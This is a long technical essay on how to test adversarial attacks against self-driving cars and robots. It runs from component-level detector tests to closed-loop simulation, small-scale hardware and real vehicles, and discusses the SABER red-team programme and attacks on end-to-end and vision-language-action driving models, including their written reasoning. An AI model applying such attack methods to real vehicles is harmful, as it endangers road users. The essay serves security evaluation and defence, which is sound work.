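For example, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, brakes at up to 6 m/s² and accepts a sign after four detections in a row. To stop at the line, its detector has to start finding the sign about 18 metres away. The attacker stands at the roadside, has the detector's weights, and wants the car to cross the line.

The team films clean and altered signs along the path the car would drive and counts the misses at each distance. The gate removes attacks that look strong but barely raise misses in the system-critical range. The original RP2 pattern from the 2023 stop-sign study would fail for this reason, while the redesigned pattern would pass.

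If a pattern fails, the team returns to the search, which takes little effort at this stage. The project should stop only if a thorough search finds no pattern that works, and that conclusion applies only to the detector tested and the attacks the team tried.

### Stage 2: closed-loop simulation

This stage requires a platform like PASS, the one used for the earlier ShapeShifter results, which connects driving software to a simulator. Researchers can insert an attack by placing an object in the scene, altering sensor data before it reaches the software, or replacing a component inside the software.

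The stop-sign test covers 45 combinations of five speeds (from 10 to 30 mph), three lighting conditions and three weather conditions. Shen and colleagues ran ten trials of each configuration they reported. With ten trials per combination, the team in the example would need 450 approaches with the clean sign and 450 with the altered one.

The simulator first has to reproduce the component-level results. ShapeShifter fooled the detector from 12 of 15 simulated positions, compared with 11 of 15 in the original paper. RP2 hid the sign in 66.4% of simulated frames, close to the original 63.5%. The researchers couldn't reproduce a third attack, SIB, so they used error injection instead, deleting detections at the attack's published rates.

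In the closed-loop runs, ShapeShifter made the car cross the stop line without stopping every time at 10 mph but never at 15 mph. Yet it hid the stop sign in a larger share of the frames within 10 metres at 15 mph (99.8%) than at 10 mph (91.3%).

The result also depended on the rest of the software. Shen and colleagues built three versions, and ShapeShifter succeeded at 10 mph in two of them but failed in the third, apparently the one that also takes stop signs from a detailed map. A team should test the version that its own car will use.

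The team also needs to report each speed separately, because a violation rate of 20% over all 45 combinations could mean the car fails one time in five in any conditions, or that it always fails at 10 mph and never at other speeds. The detailed PASS results vary the light and weather only at 25 mph, so the team can infer little from them about how rain or a low sun would affect the attack at 10 mph, the only speed where it worked.

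The correlation mentioned earlier between simulated and real approaches to the sign only partly validates the simulator. Shen and colleagues made the real recordings with a phone on the windscreen of a car driving at 10 mph, so the comparison tests the simulated images but not the simulated braking. Some correlation is likely even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the sign grows larger in both recordings as the car approaches. A stricter check would compare simulated and real miss rates at each distance.

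Suppose that, at 30 mph in clear daylight, the example car always stops for the clean sign but crosses the line in 70% of runs with the altered one. The attack passes the gate, and the 70% becomes a prediction to test in the next stages.

### Stage 3: small-scale hardware

A small car lets a team test with a real camera, computer and motors at much lower cost than a full-size car. The results apply to a full-size one only if the team scales the motion correctly. At one-tenth scale, the sign and all distances shrink to a tenth, so the sign fills as much of the image as it would for a full-size car. The camera and computer still run at their normal rates, so time isn't scaled, and speed and deceleration must both fall to a tenth.

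| | Full-size car | One-tenth-scale car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 1.34 m/s |
| Deceleration | 6 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| Braking distance | 15 m | 1.5 m |
| Processing delay | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Distance travelled during the delay | 4 m | 0.4 m |

A small car can probably brake much harder than 0.6 m/s². At 6 m/s² it would stop in 15 centimetres, equivalent to 1.5 metres for the real car. It would then tolerate errors that make the real car overrun the line, so the team has to limit its braking in software.

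*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tested attacks on two small cars, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, which followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network chose a point on the road, and the car steered towards it. The researchers ran ten trials per attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack. The figures below come from the Yahboom. Steering deviation is the average difference from normal steering, in the units of the steering command.

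| Attack | Where it enters | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.018 | – | – |
| Projected lane lines | Road surface | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4.0% |
| FGSM (one optimised step) | Image, before the network | 0.272 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| PGD (ten optimised steps) | Image, before the network | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| False steering target | After the network | 0.723 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
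| Dropped frames | Camera feed | 0.083 | +25.3% | −74.8% |

The PGD attack had an effect that a test on stored images would miss. It ran on the car's own computer and took so much processing power that it also slowed the car's responses. This delay depends on the threat model, which assumes that the attacker has already broken into the car. A printed pattern needs no computation on the car, so it would not cause the delay.

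Only the projected lane lines resemble a roadside attack. The two pixel attacks could change each colour value by more than a fifth of its full range, which is not subtle. The false steering target had the largest average effect, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.226 to 1.220. The study measured changes in steering commands but not whether any car left its lane or crashed, so it doesn't provide a violation rate.

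Its results also depend on the driving task. Losing three-quarters of the frames hardly affected steering on this track. But if the stop-sign car lost the same share of its 20 frames per second, four detections would take about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.2, and at 30 mph the car would travel almost 11 metres instead of less than 3. The team in the example therefore has to measure delays and lost frames on its own hardware and add them to the simulator.

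Hardware can also trigger functions that the team didn't simulate. According to the study, dropped frames caused timeouts that activated the car's emergency protocols in 2.1% of trials. Ten trials can't produce that percentage, so it must come from a larger set of runs. An attacker might want to cause such a stop on purpose, so the team should add it to the list of harms even if it is rare.

### Stage 4: the real vehicle

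By this stage the team has a specific prediction to test, so it needs fewer expensive runs. If the true violation rate is 70%, the car has less than a 3% chance (0.3³) of stopping correctly in all of its first three approaches. Three correct stops would therefore be good evidence against the prediction, but three runs are too few to show that the car is safe.

The team should drive at the speed assumed in the prediction and mix approaches to a clean sign with approaches to the altered one. If the results disagree with the prediction, the measurements from stage 3 help the team find the reason. For example, the real car may have a longer sign memory than the simulated one, or its camera may record the printed colours differently.

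*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that covers the last three stages. It can run driving software in the CARLA simulator, connect real computing hardware to the simulation, or send the simulation's commands to a physical vehicle. The platform includes 23 digital attacks, 10 physical attacks and 10 perception models. It also works with the Apollo and OpenPilot driving software, two laboratory vehicles and a reported five commercial vehicles, although the paper names six vehicle models.

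MetAdv can also create dangerous traffic around the car. A language model generates another road user whose behaviour threatens the car, and the platform adds background vehicles to make a collision more likely. A team can then test an altered sign and a difficult traffic situation together.

A human driver can take part while the platform records the driver's brain activity, eye movements and every takeover. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing how often drivers take over to judge a system's robustness. That measure would also depend on the driver, since a nervous driver may take over before the car has made a mistake.

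The paper describes what the platform can do but reports no test results, so it doesn't show whether an attack that succeeds in MetAdv's simulator also succeeds on the physical cars.

### What the team has to repeat

Moving to the next stage often changes an assumption behind the previous one, so the team has to repeat part of the earlier work.

| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The goal shifts from missed frames to crossing the line | The search for a pattern, aimed at the critical range |
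| The attacker can now watch how the car responds | The threat model, and a search that uses this feedback |
| The car uses a different camera, image compression or confidence threshold | The clean baseline and the error rates at each distance |
| Somebody adds or retrains a defence | An attack designed against it, normal driving tests and timing tests |
| Somebody changes the tracker or planner | The limits on perception error and the closed-loop tests |

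The change of goal matters most for the stop-sign project. If the first pattern causes no violations in stage 2, the team should redesign it, as Wang and colleagues did, before concluding that the car is safe.

A defence can also behave differently inside the full system. The small-car study proposes, but didn't test, a monitor that restarts perception when processing takes too long. If the restart also erased the tracker's memory, the car would lose its record of a sign it had already accepted. An attacker who could trigger the restart at the right moment would no longer need to hide the sign for 40 frames. A test of the monitor alone would record a quick recovery and miss this weakness.

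### SecureNN, GuardAI and GARD

Real research programmes don't follow the four stages exactly. SecureNN, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, ran from November 2019 to October 2023. Northeastern University's *Protecting Autonomous Systems From Adversarial Attacks* puts the grant at $500,000.

From the start, the project covered a broad range of threats, which Lin and Chen list in *SecureNN* as attacks from the physical world, attacks on the sensors' hardware or software, and attacks on the processor that coordinates communication. Much of the planned technical work concerned the models themselves, including new ways to generate attacks and to combine adversarial training with model compression. According to the award abstract, as copied by Grantome, the researchers also planned to test attacks and defences on prototype vehicles and drones in their laboratories.

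Hu and colleagues list one of SecureNN's two grants among their funding for PASS, so a project that did much of its work on models helped fund a tool that other researchers can use for system-level tests. That may be more useful than a few extra tests on the project's own prototypes, which other teams could not easily repeat.

GuardAI is an EU project on AI that runs on or near the device that uses it. Its main objective, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, is to develop more resilient algorithms for applications such as drones, automated vehicles and network equipment. Space Hellas' *GuardAI* gives a start date of 1 October 2024 and a length of 36 months, so the project should run until the end of September 2027.

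The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took a similar approach in an earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which concentrated on defences for machine-learning models and on shared tools for testing them. DARPA's newer programme starts with the full system.

### SABER's field exercises

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) starts with existing ground and air vehicles. A red team, which plays the attacker, tries to make them fail in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* describes the targets as systems that the military could deploy within one to three years.

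In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, programme manager Bastian (2025) compares AI testing with the six phases of US military cybersecurity testing. For AI, he lists only early versions of the first three, ending with "isolated vulnerability identification". The later phases, in which testers attack the complete system, do not yet exist for AI. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he complains that earlier work was "overly focused on the model".

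The 24-month programme has four stages. The first four months are for planning. The red team then spends nine months on an autonomous ground vehicle and nine on a drone, which leaves two months to write up the methods. Each nine-month exercise includes field experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, so the team can improve its attacks between them.

The main measure is average self-driving speed for the ground vehicle and mission success rate for the drone. Both are system-level measures, so a missed object counts only if it slows the vehicle or makes the drone's mission fail.

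DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that each experiment lasts at least seven days and that the red team has to consider several sensors at once. The red team's access to the system will vary between tests, from full knowledge to almost none. SABER can therefore measure how much an attacker's knowledge matters, whereas most component-level studies use only one level of access. The programme does not include strengthening the vehicles, but the red team will give feedback to their developers.

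Bastian measures the red team's effectiveness with the formula

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the normalised time and cost of producing the attack, and the three weights θ add up to one. The targets are for R to exceed its value in the first experiment by 10% by the second experiment, 20% by the third and 40% by the fourth.

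A higher R does not necessarily mean a more harmful attack. Suppose the weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.8. If the team halves its time and cost but slows the vehicle no further, R rises by 50%, which exceeds the final target. Cheaper attacks matter because more opponents can use them, but readers would need P on its own to judge the danger to the vehicle.

Three companies announced or received contracts in 2026. BidPulsar's *Securing artificial intelligence for battlefield effective robustness saber*, a copy of a federal notice, records a $4,699,075 award to Lockheed Martin on 1 February. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems that same month. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and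 take part in field tests.

If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground exercise would last until about February 2027 and the drone exercise until about November 2027. As of December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results. It may never publish many, because the programme is classified as secret and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

SABER still depends on component-level research. Its red team surveys existing attack methods, selects promising ones and adapts them to the vehicles. Without earlier work on adversarial patches, data poisoning and sensor attacks, the team would have much less to choose from.

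### AMLAS and the safety requirement

A staged method from safety engineering could help to join the two approaches. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduce the University of York's AMLAS method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method covers the development of a machine-learning component and its place in a larger system in six stages: scoping the safety assurance, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Developers collect evidence throughout and use it to argue that the component will be acceptably safe in the finished system.

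For the stop-sign car, scoping would begin with the requirement that the car stop before the line. The team would turn this into a requirement for the detector, such as finding the sign at least 18 metres away at 30 mph. They would use that requirement to choose data, train the model and verify it, and then check the detector again in the car.

In this order, the requirement comes from the system before anyone tests the component. A security team could use the same sequence, but it would have to account for an attacker. For example, verification would include a search for the most harmful printed pattern, and data management would include protection against altered training images.

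AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. York later published SACE, a second method that covers the whole system in its environment. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, SACE has eight stages and sits above AMLAS. A developer who completes only AMLAS therefore has a safety argument for the detector but still needs one for the car.

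### The risks of working in stages

The most common risk is that the project ends after stage 1, as most of the surveyed driving research did. Researchers can publish a component result on its own, while the next stage requires new software and different skills. A funder could reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for closed-loop tests.

Even if the project continues, the team may take the wrong defence into the next stage. Suppose a pattern hides the stop sign completely from the detector, and the team compares two ways of restoring detection. The car drives at 30 mph and processes 20 frames per second. Its tracker accepts a sign after four detections in a row and drops it after 40 misses. From 45 metres away, the car has about 45 frames before it must brake and another 45 while it brakes.

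Defence A restores detection in 40% of the frames, scattered at random, which gives the tracker about an even chance of accepting the sign before the car must brake. Defence B restores detection in only 13% of the frames, in two bursts of six. The first burst starts 25 metres from the sign, and the second starts 1.5 seconds after the first ends. The tracker accepts the sign during the first burst and still has it in memory when the car stops. A team that chose by the component score would keep Defence A, although Defence B works better in the full system.

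Interface flaws are a third risk, because each module can work as designed while the combination fails. In PASS, for example, if the tracker drops a stop sign while the car is braking, the planner treats the road as clear and speeds up again. This rule probably helped the ShapeShifter attack at 10 mph, where the car never stopped. Isolated tests of the detector and tracker could not reveal the rule.

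A simple fix would be to make the planner remember the stop line once it has started to brake, but then a false sign that appears briefly could cause a complete stop. Engineers can try both versions in a simulator in an afternoon, but changing the planner after they have approved the whole car could mean repeating months of tests.

Starting with the whole system would expose such flaws earlier, but the system has to exist first, so a company that is still choosing a detector can't begin this way. A failure is also harder to trace to one module, and field tests are expensive. The three SABER contracts alone are worth about $12.6 million, some 25 times the SecureNN grant, though the comparison is rough because SABER covers military vehicles, classified work and many kinds of attack.

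With less effort, the team could run a simple version of the whole system in simulation before stage 1. This would need only a basic tracker, planner and controller, a clean sign and some injected errors. The team could then see which errors matter and whether the modules respond sensibly to each other before spending months on an attack. SABER's schedule is similar in that DARPA expects little or nothing from the red team's tools at the first experiment and uses that experiment mainly to measure how the vehicle performs without them.

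## Systems that have no separate perception module

The staged stop-sign project began by counting the frames in which a detector missed the sign. An end-to-end car, in which one trained model turns camera images into a path or an action, may have no detector to test. Vision-language-action models, used for both cars and robots, also process text such as instructions, and some write out their reasoning before they act.

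A tester can still run such a model on recorded images and compare the path it plans for a clean sign with the path it plans for an altered one. The score then measures driving behavior, such as whether the planned speed falls to zero at the stop line. But many of these models also take the car's own speed as input. If the recorded car braked for the sign, its speed drops as the sign gets closer, and the model may plan a stop because of the falling speed even when the pattern has hidden the sign.

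This test covers the whole model but does not close the loop. *BLUE* (2026), a study of driving models that use language, points out that open-loop tests miss errors that would compound on the road. Closed-loop tests can be run in a simulator or on a physical vehicle. In *Beyond Crash*, a physical vehicle instructed to go straight steered left by 20.5° on average when it faced one pattern and right by 13.1° when it faced another.

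### Cars and robots in late 2026

Companies use "end-to-end" loosely. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says the phrase describes a way of training, not an architecture. End-to-end training adjusts every part of the network, including the parts that process images, to reduce error in the final path. The network can still have distinct parts, some of which can produce outputs an engineer can read.

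Waymo trains its system this way. Its parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model also produces objects, their attributes and the road layout, partly so that the car can check its plans while driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

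NVIDIA sells software with two complete driving stacks. One is end-to-end and runs a vision-language-action model called Alpamayo, and the other is a conventional perception and planning stack with a safety certificate. According to NVIDIA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA while the conventional one runs in parallel as a safeguard. An arbitration layer evaluates the paths from both stacks and picks one, according to Nikkei Business Special's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026), a sponsored report on a conference in Japan. A PwC consultant at the conference called combining rules with end-to-end models the mainstream approach to development.

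Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further towards a single network, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Even so, KOCPC reports that Tesla's network produces intermediate outputs for monitoring and debugging. Wayve's diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details about it.

Mercedes plans to fit Wayve's design in consumer cars within two years. The agreement is Wayve's third production deal for such cars in nine months (Musa, 2026, *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*). The Mercedes product assists a human driver, and the London rides that Wayve and Uber launched in September 2026 also kept drivers on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*).

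There is less evidence about robots in use. Feng and colleagues write that end-to-end models now drive the high-level behaviour of robots. Lower-level control often remains separate. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats the models that handle objects separately from the models that control the whole body, which have a command interface. A tester can use that interface to check whether the motor controller rejects a command that would topple the robot, whatever image led to it.

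### The image encoder

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write an end-to-end model as

y = φ(Φ(x), c).

Here x is the image, Φ is the encoder that turns it into features, c is other information such as a navigation command, φ is the rest of the model, and y is the planned path. A tester who has Φ can measure how far an altered image moves the features without running φ. This test is worth running on the widely shared encoders that Li and colleagues warn about.

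Zeng and colleagues altered input images to attack models through the encoder, without access to the parameters of φ. They report that the images degraded both single-model and modular end-to-end systems, on recorded data and in closed-loop simulation. They also report that images made on one model worked on others.

However, the size of the change in the features does not reliably predict how much driving suffers. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) altered pixels to push the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value. One planner, DiffusionDrive, drove as well as before, and three others lost 19% to 23% of their driving score. When the researchers instead aimed for dangerous paths, with the same limit on pixel changes, the four planners lost 40% to 80%. A car may therefore be easy to mislead even if its encoder looks robust in isolation. Attacking the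 features may have worked better for Zeng and colleagues because they concentrated their changes on the road and on the regions the encoder weights most heavily.

### The part that scores candidate paths

The four planners that Bouzidi and colleagues tested each choose a path from a fixed set of candidates, as many as 16,384 in one case, instead of generating a new one. A trained scoring component rates every candidate using the camera features, and the planner returns the highest-rated one.

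Let s be the rating of the best safe candidate and u the rating of the best unsafe one. The planner makes a dangerous choice when s − u falls below zero, so a tester can measure s − u on clean images to see how close the car already is to a bad decision. Bouzidi and colleagues argue that this margin is often small.

The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. The planner receives the recorded images and returns a path, which NAVSIM scores for faults such as collisions and leaving the road. Like any test on recorded images, this is not closed loop.

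The attacker in the study knew the whole model. The digital attack changed the front camera's pixels by up to 3% of their range and recalculated the changes for every frame. The patch attack used one pattern for all scenes, which the researchers pasted digitally onto images of nearby vehicles rather than printing it.

| Planner | Score lost to patch, one drive | Score lost to patch, all drives | Score lost to digital changes | Collision rate, clean → digital changes |
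|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 18.5% | 13.4% | 60.0% | 1.0% → 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 15.2% | 2.9% | 80.1% | 11.3% → 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 10.2% | 7.4% | 72.9% | 9.5% → 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 26.2% | 3.3% | 39.8% | 7.9% → 25.8% |

Bouzidi and colleagues single out GTRS-Aug, which resisted the patch best in the one-drive test but lost almost three-quarters of its score to digital changes. The one-drive result is weak evidence because all the collision rates are multiples of one-twelfth, so the drive probably supplied only twelve scenes, in which case the patch added one collision for GTRS-Aug. GTRS-DP shows the contrast better, since over all the drives it lost the least to the patch and the most to digital changes. A single pattern that has to work in every scene is much harder to find than a new change for each frame, so a low loss to the patch may reflect the difficulty of the search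 more than the robustness of the planner.

The study's attack success rates are even less informative, which shows that scoring the whole model does not help if the tester uses the wrong measure. In the one-drive test, a patch of random texture had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug, although the collision rate did not change and the score fell by only 0.01%.

GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense already predict the risk of collision for each candidate. Those predictions use the same camera features as the rest of the planner, so an attack on the images can corrupt the predictions too. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend a separate safety filter between the scoring part and the car but did not test one.

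### Intermediate outputs

If a model lists objects, a tester can still run the component-level test on that list. Understanding AI explains that Waymo's engineers can compare the objects reported by the sensor-fusion part with those known to be in the scene. The result is less informative than it would be in a modular car, because the planner also receives the embeddings. The list could include a pedestrian while the embeddings lead the planner to choose a path through her, so the tester has to score the list and the path together.

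Written reasoning raises the same problem. In closed-loop tests, *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports separate attacks on the paths and the reasoning of two versions of Alpamayo. Attacks on the path succeeded in 72% of cases against version 1 and 48% against version 1.5. Attacks on the meaning of the reasoning succeeded in 48% to 62% of cases against version 1 and 40% to 44% against version 1.5. These are not violation rates. Some runs were unsafe even without an attack, and in those runs the attacks tended to make the failure happen earlier. The results apply only to Alpamayo itself, whereas NVIDIA's production software adds a conventional stack and an arbitration layer.

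### Safety rules after the model

A controller or rule that acts on the model's output is the easiest part to isolate, since its input is just a path or a command. Finding out whether it protects the car requires a closed-loop test, such as the one in *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers ran two end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. Interfuser also has a safety controller that restricts its actions. Both agents drove one 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. The researchers altered the camera images but no other sensor data. They simulated blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and ghost objects. The attacker could not query either agent or read its parameters. Each attack affected every frame, every fourth frame, or every eleventh frame (about twice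 a second).

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. The averages below combine all the settings of each attack.

| Attack on the cameras | Settings | Transfuser, average score (range) | Interfuser, average score (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 74 |
| Blur | 3 | 18 (0.1–36) | 33 (1–70) |
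| Ghost objects | 6 | 29 (1–60) | 52 (35–70) |
| Coloured stripes | 9 | 44 (0.3–100) | 68 (13–100) |

Very different drives can score near zero. With blur in every frame, Transfuser covered 65% of the route and incurred penalties equivalent to about a dozen collisions with vehicles. With the strongest stripes in every frame, it got stuck after 3 metres and had no recorded offences.

The scores match exact products of the penalties, which suggests a single run for each setting. One collision on a completed route lowers the score by 40 points, so chance could explain many of the differences. For example, Transfuser got a perfect score with strong stripes in every fourth frame, but the same stripes in every eleventh frame lowered its score by the equivalent of three collisions. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to attribute to chance, but the finer rankings are not reliable.

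Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that route rules can overrule a false turn. But the two agents differ in other ways, so running Interfuser with its controller switched off would have been a better test. Even without an attack, the controller made Interfuser stop unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time with a quarter of the route left.

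The researchers then built an attack detector, also called AD². It compares the images from three cameras with each other and with the previous frame, on the assumption that an attack makes them inconsistent. It takes 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics processor and does not need access to the driving model. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples from a route it had not trained on.

In this part of the study, the detector ran in open loop. It classified recorded frames, and no car acted on its alarms. The researchers tested it only against the three kinds of attack in its training data, and the attacker did not know about the detector. It raised no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 600. At 20 frames a second, that would mean a false alarm every 30 seconds, which matters if each alarm triggers the emergency stop that the researchers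 suggest.

### How small a unit can be tested

One view is that the whole model is now the smallest unit worth testing. The encoder results support this view, since a large change in the features did not impair one planner's driving. Retraining end to end can also change every part at once, so a result for one part may not hold after the next software update. An interface simple enough to test may also discard information that good driving requires. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told a conference that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug" but that codifying human values proved very difficult. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, whose company keeps its interfaces, agrees that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient to drive well (Understanding AI quotes both).

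One argument for keeping interfaces is that they help engineers diagnose failures. If an end-to-end car drives past an altered stop sign, an engineer cannot tell from its path whether the pattern hid the sign or the model gives stop signs little weight. The second explanation is plausible because some CARLA agents seemed to give stop signs low priority. With a list of detected objects, the engineer can tell the two apart and knows what to repair.

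Enforcement needs an interface even more than diagnosis does. A checker that receives only the path and the car's speed can block impossible steering, but it cannot make the car stop at a line without the line's position. A perception contract likewise needs an estimate whose error it can bound.

Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has not published the comparison behind this claim. It has more driverless experience than its critics, but Axios notes that it would also benefit if regulators adopted a standard that favours its long head start.

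The first view is right that only a closed-loop test of the whole model can support a claim about how the car drives. But this doesn't require removing the interfaces, because a maker can train a model end to end and still have it output objects, as Waymo does. Feng and colleagues likewise reject purely component-level analysis of robots but want runtime checks and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands.

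How much protection a check gives depends on where it gets its information. Waymo's validation uses, at least in part, objects that the driving model itself produces, so an attack that removed a pedestrian from those objects might get past both the model and the check. NVIDIA's conventional stack has its own perception, so an attacker would also have to fool that perception or exploit the arbitration layer. The arbitration layer therefore needs its own component-level test. The tester can give it one safe path and one dangerous path, vary how plausible the dangerous one looks, and record which path it picks.
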